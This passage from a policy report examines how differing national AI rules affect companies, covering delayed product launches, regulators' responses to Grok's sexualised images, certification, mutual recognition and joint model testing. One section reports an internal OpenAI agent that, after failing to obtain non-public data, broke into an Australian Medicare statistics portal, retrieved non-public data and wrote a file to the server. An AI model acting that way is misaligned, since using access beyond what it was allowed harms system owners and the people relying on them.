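The best evidence of observed effects comes from the GDPR. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies that found a 2.1% fall in technology companies' profits and a rise of 0.1% to 0.6% in production costs. The effects were modest, but they fell mainly on small companies, and large ones gained from the resulting market concentration. Because the GDPR is one law for the whole EU, this is evidence about the burden of having a rule rather than the burden of rules that differ between countries.

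The claim that differing rules particularly affect smaller companies still rests mostly on the theory of duplicated costs. According to Zawya, an earlier WTO report warned that fragmented AI regulation may particularly affect smaller companies' trade. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) says the costs are disproportionate but gives no figures.

Surveys of compliance costs could also miss the companies that fragmentation hurts most. A small developer that never enters the Korean market because of the paperwork spends nothing on Korean compliance, so its cost appears as zero. But a small company that never wanted to sell abroad pays nothing extra when foreign rules differ.

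### A study that could measure the difference

Researchers could learn more by following companies before and after two jurisdictions agree to recognise each other's AI tests. If the EU and South Korea signed such an agreement, for example, researchers could compare companies that sell in both markets with similar companies that sell in the EU and a country outside the agreement.

If average annual compliance costs fell from €300,000 to €220,000 in the first group and from €300,000 to €280,000 in the second, the agreement would have saved each company about €60,000 a year. The other €20,000 of the first group's drop would probably have come from something that affected both groups, such as better software for writing documentation. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups' costs would have changed by the same amount without the agreement.

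Companies would need to record their costs before the agreement, and to separate work done for one country from work they could use in both. It is better to ask them how many hours they spent repeating a test for a second regulator than whether regulation is a burden. The researchers should also count how many small companies enter the other market, and check whether more faulty systems reach users there.

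Even a good result might not apply to other countries. Governments are more likely to sign such agreements with countries they trust and whose rules are already similar, so the savings between the EU and China, for example, could be quite different.

The EU's staggered deadlines make an easier study possible in the meantime. High-risk systems in fields such as hiring will come under the AI Act's rules eight months before AI in regulated products does. Researchers could compare the two groups' costs during those months, although product makers will already be spending money to prepare. This could replace some forecasts of the Act's cost with observations, but measuring the extra cost of differing rules would still require data from companies that sell under more than one law.

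## Case evidence: product launches and incidents across borders

No dataset yet isolates the effects of differing AI rules, so people who argue about them often rely on examples, such as a chatbot that reached Europe months late. A well-documented case can show that differing rules cause a particular problem, but not how often, because newspapers report a famous company's delayed launch and not the thousands of products that launch on time.

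### Products that launched late or not at all

In their ProMarket article, Fritz and Giardini gave four examples as early evidence that the AI market was fragmenting. Meta had delayed its AI tools in the EU, Apple was keeping its AI features out of Europe, Apple had removed generative AI apps from its Chinese App Store, and OpenAI had left China. Only the App Store removals clearly followed from a law about AI.

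The table adds other well-known cases.

| Product and market | What happened | How long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | OpenAI blocked Italian users after a regulator's order in March 2023 | Four weeks | Data protection law |
| Google's Bard chatbot, EU | Google left the EU out of its wide launch in May 2023 | Two months | Data protection law |
| Generative AI apps, China | Apple removed more than 100 apps in August 2023 | Until the developer has a Chinese licence | AI law |
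| Meta AI, EU | Meta put off the launch in June 2024 | Nine months | Data protection law |
| OpenAI's models, China | OpenAI began blocking developers in July 2024 | No end date announced | Probably geopolitics |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, EU | Apple left out the EU in October 2024 | Five months | Competition law |
| DeepSeek's app, South Korea | New downloads stopped in February 2025 | Ten weeks | Data protection law |
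| Live translation on Apple's AirPods, EU | Apple left out the EU in September 2025 | Three months | Competition law |
| Grok, Malaysia | The communications regulator blocked it in January 2026 | 12 days | Law on obscene content |

Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms work with rivals' products, for delaying Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the EU. Macs there had the features from October 2024, but iPhones had to wait. The Commission had designated the iPhone's operating system under the Digital Markets Act but not the Mac's, whereas the AI Act does not distinguish between laptops and phones. This supports Apple's account of which law was responsible, but it is disputed whether the law required a delay. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took Apple's decision as an admission that the features would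 hamper competitors.

Meta delayed launching its AI assistant in Europe over personal data. In June 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta agreed, but said it could only offer Europeans a second-rate assistant without this data, so it would not launch there yet. When it launched in March 2025, with text chat only, it said it had not trained the model on its EU users' data. The privacy rules therefore had not made a launch impossible, and at least part of the delay was Meta's choice.

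OpenAI had never listed China among the countries it served, but developers there had been using its models anyway. In 2024 it started blocking them, and it did not cite Chinese AI rules. Rivalry between the United States and China is a more likely explanation than those rules, although Chinese law would also have kept OpenAI from offering a public chatbot without official approval.

Identical AI laws would have prevented few of these delays, since most came from privacy or competition law. A delay in one market also doesn't show by itself that differences between countries' rules caused it. If every country had adopted the GDPR, Meta might have sorted out its use of personal data before launching anywhere, or its assistant might have been late everywhere.

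### The Brussels effect

A company that faces a strict rule in one large market may follow it everywhere. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012, because foreign companies often follow EU rules worldwide. This makes differing rules less of a problem for companies, but people in other countries then live under a rule their own government did not choose.

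Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The market must be too large to abandon, and its government must have the expertise to enforce rules and the will to set strict ones. The rule must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. The product must also be hard to divide, so that making a separate version for the strict market costs more than applying the strict rule everywhere.

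Suppose a chatbot earns its developer €10 million a year in the EU after the cost of complying with a strict rule. A separate European version would cost another €3 million. If following the rule elsewhere loses the developer only €2 million in other markets, it will follow the rule everywhere. If the loss would be €8 million, it will pay for the separate version. A developer that earned only €1 million in the EU would do better to stay out.

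Whether an AI rule spreads across borders seems to depend on which part of a system it covers. Rules for the model itself, such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, are the most likely to spread. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. The signatures are only weak evidence of a Brussels effect, because several signatories had published their own safety frameworks before the code existed.

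Companies can vary a product's features by country much more easily than they can vary the underlying model. Meta and Apple both gave Europeans a different product from the one they offered Americans. In January 2026, after its chatbot Grok had produced a large number of sexualised images, xAI introduced a general restriction and a location-based one on the same day. According to Interaksyon's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualized AI deepfakes*, xAI restricted image editing for Grok users, but blocked the generation of images of people in revealing clothing only in places where such images were illegal. British regulators asked only for protection within the UK. Their announcement, reprinted in NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, said that platforms could provide this without stopping users elsewhere from seeing the content.

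### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025 xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok. Users of Musk's social network X could upload a photo of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or roughly three a second, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

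Governments responded to the Grok "undressing" controversy within days, under whatever laws they already had. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) logged the first two weeks of responses, and *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026) counted action in at least eight countries by 26 January.

| Jurisdiction | Legal basis | First step in 2026 | Result by early December |
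|---|---|---|---|
| France | Criminal law | Prosecutors announced an investigation, 2 January | Investigating judges took over in May |
| India | Information Technology Act and 2021 rules | Notice to X, 3 January | X blocked over 3,500 items and deleted over 600 accounts; officials wanted more |
| Indonesia | Rules on online content and services | Block, 10 January | X promised changes; the ministry set conditions for reopening |
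| Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Act | Block, 11 January | Access back by 23 January, after new safeguards |
| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act | Investigation, 12 January | No decision |
| Canada | Federal privacy law | Investigation, 15 January | Violation found on 11 June |
| European Union | Digital Services Act | Formal proceedings, 26 January | No decision |
| Netherlands | GDPR and Dutch Civil Code | Formal notice from a private group, 4 February | Court ban on 26 March |
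| Oregon and Virginia | Consumer protection law | Lawsuits, 23 November | Pending |

The French investigation also covers alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), which reports that Musk did not appear when prosecutors summoned him in April.

At least three countries blocked Grok, and all three had obtained promises or new safeguards by 23 January. The third was the Philippines, which announced on 21 January that it would restore access because Grok's developer had pledged to remove image-manipulation tools, according to Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). X announced its new limits on 14 January, four days after Indonesia's block and two days after the British media regulator, Ofcom, opened its investigation. Many governments were pressing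 X that week, so it is impossible to tell from the timing whose pressure worked. Unlike slower procedures, blocking also cuts off every lawful use of a service before anyone has proved a violation. Ofcom (2026) said that it was unlikely to seek court-ordered blocks routinely, because of their effect on freedom of expression, and that it had to let X respond before deciding anything.

The limits did not fully work. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, including some of an American politician.

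### A Dutch order with effects abroad

The first binding ban on Grok by a European court came from a private lawsuit. Offlimits, a Dutch centre that deals with online sexual abuse, thought regulators were moving too slowly. It sent xAI and X a formal notice on 4 February and won in the Amsterdam District Court 50 days later. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits persuaded the judges by testing the companies' claims about Grok. On 9 March, the companies wrote to Offlimits categorically denying that Grok could still make sexualised images. The same day, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualised video of a real person from one photograph.

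xAI argued that users were responsible because they wrote the prompts. Ireland's communications minister had taken the same view in January. The court disagreed, since xAI designs and runs the system and can stop it from making the images. It held that undressing people without their consent violates the GDPR, and that helping people to produce child sexual abuse material is unlawful under the Dutch Civil Code.

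The order protects people who live in the Netherlands. xAI can find out roughly where a user is, but it does not check where the person in a photo lives. Offlimits (2026) therefore argues that xAI can obey only by switching off the undressing feature worldwide. If so, a court in a country of 18 million people has produced something like a Brussels effect, mainly because of whom the order protects rather than the size of the Dutch market. The British approach protects people in the UK from seeing illegal content, so xAI can comply by changing the product only for users there.

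Offlimits won the case, and its interpretation of the ruling goes further than the court did on some points. The judges found that they lacked jurisdiction over X's American parent company for generated images of fictitious children outside the Netherlands. The penalty is also small, at €100,000 a day up to a maximum of €10 million. According to Clubic, SpaceX put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in the filing for its stock market listing.

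### Why the response to Grok was slow

These laws did not conflict, because xAI could have obeyed them all by removing the feature.

Differences between the laws still mattered. Blocking by location let xAI keep offering some images where they were legal, as critics of fragmentation would predict. Legal definitions also varied. Australia's online safety regulator said in January that the images of children it had reviewed so far did not meet the Australian legal threshold for child sexual abuse material.

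In Britain, the bigger problem was a gap in the law. The Online Safety Act covers search services, pornography and services where users share content with each other. Ofcom could investigate images that people posted on X, but it concluded in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. In Canada, the privacy commissioner found after five months that X and xAI had broken the law (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026), but the commissioner cannot impose fines or order a company to change its product (Reuters, *Musk’s Grok accused of violating Canadian privacy laws on deepfakes*, 2026).

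In the EU, the main problem was enforcement. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X a "low risk item". The Commission had not decided its case more than ten months after opening it. Vergnolle also notes that the Commission faces intense American pressure to enforce the Act less.

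Vergnolle doubts that the EU's new ban on AI "nudification" tools is better than enforcing the old law. That seems right for X, which the old law plainly covers. It is less convincing for image-generating apps with no social network attached, since Britain's experience suggests that a regulator may have no rule to enforce against them. A breach of a ban on a particular use is also easier to prove in court than a poor risk assessment.

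Better coordination might have saved some time, since each regulator collected its own evidence about the same product. The regulators already had a forum, the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, but it has no enforcement power, and Ofcom told Jahangir that national laws limit what its members can share. In November, Oregon and Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits, each under its own consumer protection law. Both states accuse the company of allowing the images in order to win users, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Jurisdictions can evidently act together without having the same law, although this is easier for two American states, which share a legal system and a language.

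### The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In the Australian case, nobody with the power to respond knew about the incident for almost three months. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI AI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Some other reports date the breach to 18 June because of the time difference. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach.

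| Australian dates | Days | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had not recorded the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | The news had not reached the prime minister's office |

OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, but admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

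OpenAI eventually emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email a day and a half after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, after a weekend. OpenAI had offered to brief the agency's security team, but the agency did not ask it for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and says that Altman did not mention the flaw.

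The direct harm appears to have been small. The portal provides health statistics to the public, and Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that both sides found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had written files to a government server. OpenAI's public account did not confirm this, but in its email of 10 September, quoted by Information Age, the company said the model had created "a small test file" there.

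### Who had to tell Australia?

Probably nobody outside the Australian government had a legal duty to report the breach. Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information that they hold. That duty would have fallen on Services Australia, which did not know about the breach, and it would not have covered aggregate statistics anyway. Australia had no law requiring an AI developer to report what its agent had done to someone else's computer.

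California's SB 53 covers OpenAI but probably did not apply to this breach either, because nobody died or was injured and there was no sign of a catastrophe. Even if it had applied, OpenAI would have reported to California's emergency office, with no duty under SB 53 to inform a foreign government. Vietnam's law, which counts significant harm to cybersecurity as an incident, might have covered a similar breach in Vietnam.

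Differing national rules did not cause the delay, because no duty to one government kept OpenAI from writing to another. Under a duty to report within 72 hours of discovery, like the one in New York's RAISE Act, Australia would have heard by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. That duty would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Shortening that period requires better monitoring inside the company. The government was responsible for the last nine days, and an emergency contact that staff watched around the clock could have removed most of them without a new law.

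Albanese described the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been affected. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. The breach has also strengthened the government's case for the dedicated AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027.

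Such a law could fill the gap for Australia, but if every country that suffers an incident writes its own reporting rule, developers who now have no one to notify will have dozens of forms to fill in. Australia has not yet written its rule, so it can still avoid much of this duplication. For example, it could accept reports in the common format that the OECD proposed in 2025 and ask only for the few extra details its own agencies need.

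## Shared standards, certification and mutual recognition in use

When a government accepts a foreign safety approval, it lets a product reach its own people because somebody abroad has checked it. This goes further than accepting a foreign incident report, which the government only has to read. Many governments already accept foreign approvals for machinery and radio equipment, but only after several organisations have each done a different job.

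### How a foreign certificate comes to count

Suppose a company in Seoul makes AI software that looks for tumours on chest scans and wants to sell it to hospitals in France. There are five steps between testing the software in Seoul and selling it in France.

| Link | Its job | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Defines what to measure and how | Two laboratories get results that nobody can compare |
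| Test or audit | Compares the software, or the company, with the standard | The certificate rests on the company's own paperwork |
| Certifier | Reviews the evidence and issues the certificate | Hospitals have only the company's word |
| Accreditor | Checks that the certifier is competent and independent | Buyers cannot tell a careless certifier from a careful one |
| Legal agreement | Obliges France to accept the Korean certificate | The company pays for a second assessment in Europe |

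The organisations that check AI systems have their own standards. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises a technical report on assessing AI, lists several, including ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories, 17065 for product certifiers and 17011 for accreditors. Accreditors also review each other, so one in Paris can trust a laboratory accredited by one in Seoul, but regulators are not bound to do the same.

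The PIP breast implant case shows how certification can fail. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP, the manufacturer, had filled implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved the company's quality system, but PIP hid the silicone from the auditors and nobody routinely tested the implants.

Switzerland lost mutual recognition for medical devices in May 2021, because the EU declined to update their agreement for its new device law while talks on a wider treaty were failing. Although the devices were no less safe than before, Swiss manufacturers then needed a representative inside the EU, and the EU stopped accepting new certificates from Switzerland's assessor.

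Mutual recognition can also cover testing without covering the rules themselves. Under the 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, an American laboratory can test radio equipment against European rules. The manufacturer avoids dealing with an overseas laboratory but still has to satisfy both sets of rules.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation

ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes a management system, the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) lists the standard's controls, which include an AI policy, a way for staff to report concerns, records of data and computing resources, and a process for assessing an AI system's impact on people.

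Independent auditors certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and since 2025 another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for those auditors. Mutual recognition of the certificates therefore lacks only a legal agreement. But even with an agreement, a French regulator would learn little about the tumour software from the certificate. It would show that the company has a procedure for assessing harm, but not that the product is lawful in France or anywhere else. It also would not show how many tumours the software misses, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on that.

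The certificate can still save work, since a company with good records can answer many regulators' questions from the same files. But the records needed for the certificate often match regulators' questions only loosely. For example, when NIST, the US standards institute, compared the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 with its own risk management framework, it paired the framework's call for an inventory of AI systems with ISO guidance on documenting data, tools, computing power and staff. One set of records could meet both, but only if the company had organised it by AI system.

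### European standards and the presumption of conformity

The AI Act sets many of its requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities in all 27 member states must assume it meets the matching legal requirements unless they can show otherwise.

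This is much stronger than anything ISO/IEC 42001 offers, and it is open to companies from any country. But it has been slow to arrive. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, reported that the standards had been due by August 2025. That October, the two bodies decided that they could publish a draft without the usual formal vote if it did well in its public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this an "exceptional and temporary measure".

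The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced. It has carried a presumption of conformity since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. By then the EU had postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late.

EN 18286 covers quality management systems, so it too is mainly about how a company works. Other standards in the series have to cover how the AI system itself performs. The EU could have relied on ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, but that standard lets an organisation set its own objectives for AI, while the Act requires a system that protects health, safety and fundamental rights. The Seoul company's ISO certificate may cover many of the same requirements, but it does not give the company a presumption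 of conformity with the Act.

The EU has begun to count compliance with some of its other laws towards compliance with the AI Act. The July amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), treats some systems that satisfy the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. By August 2027 the Commission must also identify where product safety law already gives equal protection, so that companies can skip the overlapping AI duties. The EU needs this much work to make its own laws fit together, so agreements between legislatures will probably take longer.

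### Assessors outside the EU

Article 39 of the AI Act allows an assessment body in another country to do the work of a European one. The body must meet the same requirements or ensure equivalent compliance, and its country must have an agreement with the EU. Under the Act's preamble, the Commission should actively seek such agreements. The EU's existing agreements cover listed types of product, so it would have to extend one to AI or negotiate a new one. The EU has no agreement with South Korea for medical devices, so the Seoul company needs a European assessor.

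Article 39 would make no difference to the hiring tool in the earlier examples. The Act lets providers of most high-risk systems in its listed fields, including employment, assess their own systems, so nobody issues a certificate that a foreign government could recognise. The Act requires outside assessors mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need them.

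Europe also needs enough assessors of its own. The July amendment lets a certifier apply once for approval under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law provides for this. That should help firms that already certify medical devices start certifying AI systems, though they will still have to hire people who can assess them.

### One requirement through a crosswalk

A crosswalk only matches the requirements of two frameworks, so it needs no accreditor or legal agreement. NIST (2023) made one with Singapore's media and technology regulator. It is a three-page table that lists 19 broad categories of NIST's framework beside processes in AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* points out that the matches are not one-to-one and that the table left out AI Verify's technical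 tests because NIST's framework had no testing software to match them with.

A second crosswalk covers generative AI in finer detail. NIST (2025) matches MS-2.11-002, a fairness action from NIST's guidance on generative AI, with AI Verify's process 7.2.1. Under that process, a company chooses suitable benchmarks, prepares prompts that could draw out toxic or harmful answers, runs them, and has people deliberately attack the system (red-teaming).

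| What the NIST action suggests | Does AI Verify's process 7.2.1 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Red-team the system with prompts that might expose bias | Largely |
| Measure how well it works for each demographic group | Only if the chosen benchmark does so |
| Run field tests with members of those groups | No |
| Apply fairness metrics when the system feeds into a decision or score | No |
| Sample real use and count denigrating content | No |

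A Singaporean company that wants to show an American customer that it follows NIST's advice can reuse its prompts, its instructions to red-teamers and its results, but it still has to do most of the list. AI Verify has a separate process for monitoring fairness after launch, which would help with the last row, but the 2025 crosswalk does not mention it.

Some matches are much looser. One accountability process, 9.10.1, is matched with more than 15 NIST actions. These include defining which groups of people should give feedback and checking that those running the feedback exercises did not help develop the model. A company could complete the process without doing both.

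The crosswalk also does not settle whether a result is good enough. AI Verify sets no pass mark, and under process 7.2.1 people such as the product manager and the risk team decide whether the scores are acceptable. Both frameworks are voluntary, so neither government has promised to accept anything. *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, a statement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), describes the interoperability of the two frameworks as "achieved". That is true in the sense that a company can now look up where they overlap.

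### Recognising a whole legal system

The EU recognises foreign rules most extensively in data protection. Under the GDPR, the Commission can decide that another country protects personal data adequately, and companies can then send data there without further safeguards. The EU's highest court has interpreted "adequate" to mean essentially equivalent, so the foreign law can differ in form. South Korea has had such a decision since December 2021, which gives a server operator in Dublin a simple legal route for sending applicants' files to an employer in Seoul.

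Countries can close gaps between their rules without rewriting their laws. Before the EU recognized Japan's data protection as adequate in 2019, Japan adopted supplementary rules that apply only to personal data from the EU.

Decisions for the United States have been much less stable. The first, Safe Harbour, dates from 2000. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, challenged transfers under it after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, and the court struck it down in October 2015. The court struck down its replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2020, when more than 5,000 companies were using it. In both cases the court objected mainly that American authorities had too much access to Europeans' data and that Europeans had too little redress. Even companies that had followed every rule lost their legal basis for transfers under the decision on the day of the judgment.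 A third decision followed in 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

The Brussels think tank CERRE wants to apply the concept of adequacy to AI. Its *Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents three reports meant to give the G7 and its partners a common understanding of "AI adequacy". In one of them, the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri argues that principles drawn from the GDPR and the AI Act could help identify a global approach. AI adequacy would be milder than Trager and colleagues' proposal that countries ban imports from uncertified jurisdictions.

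An adequacy decision for AI would be harder to make than one for data. The Commission can assess whether any country's law protects personal data from misuse, but AI law covers medical devices, hiring, policing and weapons risks, and a country might do well on one and badly on another. Many countries also have little AI law to assess. Half of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied had no binding AI provisions of their own. Separate decisions for each field would be more realistic, but they would be closer to ordinary mutual recognition. If the principles come from European law, other governments may see AI adequacy as a test of how closely they have copied the EU.

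### Certification and labels as a common layer

Recent proposals would leave national laws as they are and standardise the evidence that companies give to regulators. In their roadmap for standards bodies, Faveri and colleagues make certification "the unifying layer" between different rules. A single audit could then produce evidence for several governments. This would take years, as their roadmap for the public sector schedules verification systems for years three and four and cross-border integration for years four and five. Certification can also become fragmented. Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, and say that companies are unsure whom to hire to check their compliance.

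Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a label that software can read. Each AI system would carry a structured file with three kinds of information:

- At least one overall measure of fairness and one that compares groups
- The energy used by the final training run and, under standard test conditions, by the finished system
- Where the training data came from and what licences cover it

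A regulator's software could read the file and apply that country's own limits.

Wasi and colleagues take their model from the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. It spread without a treaty because the US government began to require it from suppliers. This route is promising because a government can change what it buys faster than it can change foreign law. They also argue that the GDPR succeeded because companies could put it into practice through ISO 27001, an information security standard. That precedent is weaker, because an ISO 27001 certificate gives no presumption of compliance with the GDPR. Wasi and colleagues also note that ISO 27001 governs how a company works, while an AI label has to describe how a product behaves, which can change after certification.

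One weakness of the label is that the company chooses the fairness measure. In the earlier lending example, a bank that approved everyone who would repay would do perfectly on a measure that compares error rates. But the ratio between the two groups' approval rates would be 0.63, well below the 0.8 that American regulators have long used as a warning sign in hiring. The bank could report the first measure and leave out the second. The label's three core categories also omit dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to build a weapon, which are the main focus of laws like California's SB 53. And somebody has to check that the figures are true, so the label still needs a certifier and an accreditor.

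### Who writes the standards

Critics object that large companies dominate standards committees because they can pay experts to attend meetings for years. European drafting has also been hard for outsiders to follow. According to the AI Standards Hub, getting a clear picture before the first drafts went out for comment required "insider access to committee meetings" or piecing together minutes and draft work programmes. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, has dealt with a complaint that questioned the transparency rules and the range of experts on the drafting committee. Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), charges at least €149.80 for its edition of the finished standard, EN 18286, although the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest requires access to them.

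Poorer countries have a further complaint, because world trade law requires governments to base their product regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A country that could not afford to send anyone to the committee that wrote a standard may therefore have to justify departing from it. Wasi and colleagues accept that standards can shut out small firms and firms from the Global South, and they want open formats, free reference software and public help with the cost. Those measures would make standards easier to use but would not give anyone more say in their contents.

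Defenders of the European process reply that it is more open than critics suggest. The consumer organisation ANEC has contributed to EN 18286 "from the beginning", according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and the public enquiry is open to all national members and stakeholders. Companies may also ignore a harmonised standard and prove compliance in another way, but doing so alone is expensive, so small firms will mostly follow the standard. The accelerated procedure also makes the process less open, because when CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, they leave comments from the enquiry for the next version.

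The other main objection is that committees settle questions of value as though they were technical. Suppose 1,000 people have chest scans and 20 of them have tumours. On a sensitive setting, the Seoul company's software finds 19 tumours and raises 100 false alarms. On a cautious setting, it finds 16 and raises 20. A committee that requires software to find at least 95% of tumours has decided that finding three more tumours is worth frightening 80 more healthy people and sending them for further tests. Doctors, patients and health ministries in different countries could reasonably disagree with that choice.

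The Commission reviews standards to catch any that depart from the law, but the AI Act asks only for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so reviewers have little to compare a standard's figure with. A better reply is that, as with the credit score, a committee can standardise how to count missed tumours and false alarms and let each country's health ministry set the limits.

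## Joint testing experiments by national AI institutes

If France is to rely on a South Korean test of an AI model, French testers running the same test should get roughly the same result. Since November 2024, a network of national AI institutes has run three joint exercises to work out how to test models in comparable ways. In the first exercise, three institutes gave one model the same maths problems and got three different scores.

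### The network and its exercises

The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing. The UK became the network's coordinator. Most of the members' institutes are research bodies, although the EU's AI Office is also a regulator.

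The figures below come from *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes), *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran the models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
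| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | School maths, reading, and questions in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore | First maths scores ranged from 89.9% to 96.4% |
| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages; hacking tasks | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated one language each; the UK ran the hacking tasks | One model gave acceptable answers 85% of the time, the other 74% |
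| AI agents, July 2025 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks; two more for hacking | 156 tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations; the UK, the EU and Australia ran the hacking tasks | On fraud and data leaks, one model passed 46% of tasks on average, the other 23% |

### One maths test, three scores

Llama-3.1 405B is a model from Meta that anyone can download. In the pilot, all three institutes gave it the same school maths problems, along with eight worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. They also gave it a reading test that includes questions whose answers are not in the text. The reading score measures how closely the model's answers match the correct ones.

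| Institute | Maths, first score | Maths, after checking | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The teams shared their code and reviewed the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their software extracted the final number in different ways. A model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong if it writes "1,250 dollars" where the software accepts only "1250", or if it reaches the length limit before giving its answer. Correcting these differences raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points.

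If all three countries had required a score of 95%, the model's first scores would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore. After the correction, the model would also have passed in Singapore but still failed in Britain by 0.2 points, less than the British score's margin of error of 0.6. The American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight worked examples. The British team had apparently used different ones, which might explain the remaining gap.

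A foreign regulator could not have spotted the problem from Singapore's first score alone. It would also have needed the model's answers and the scoring code.

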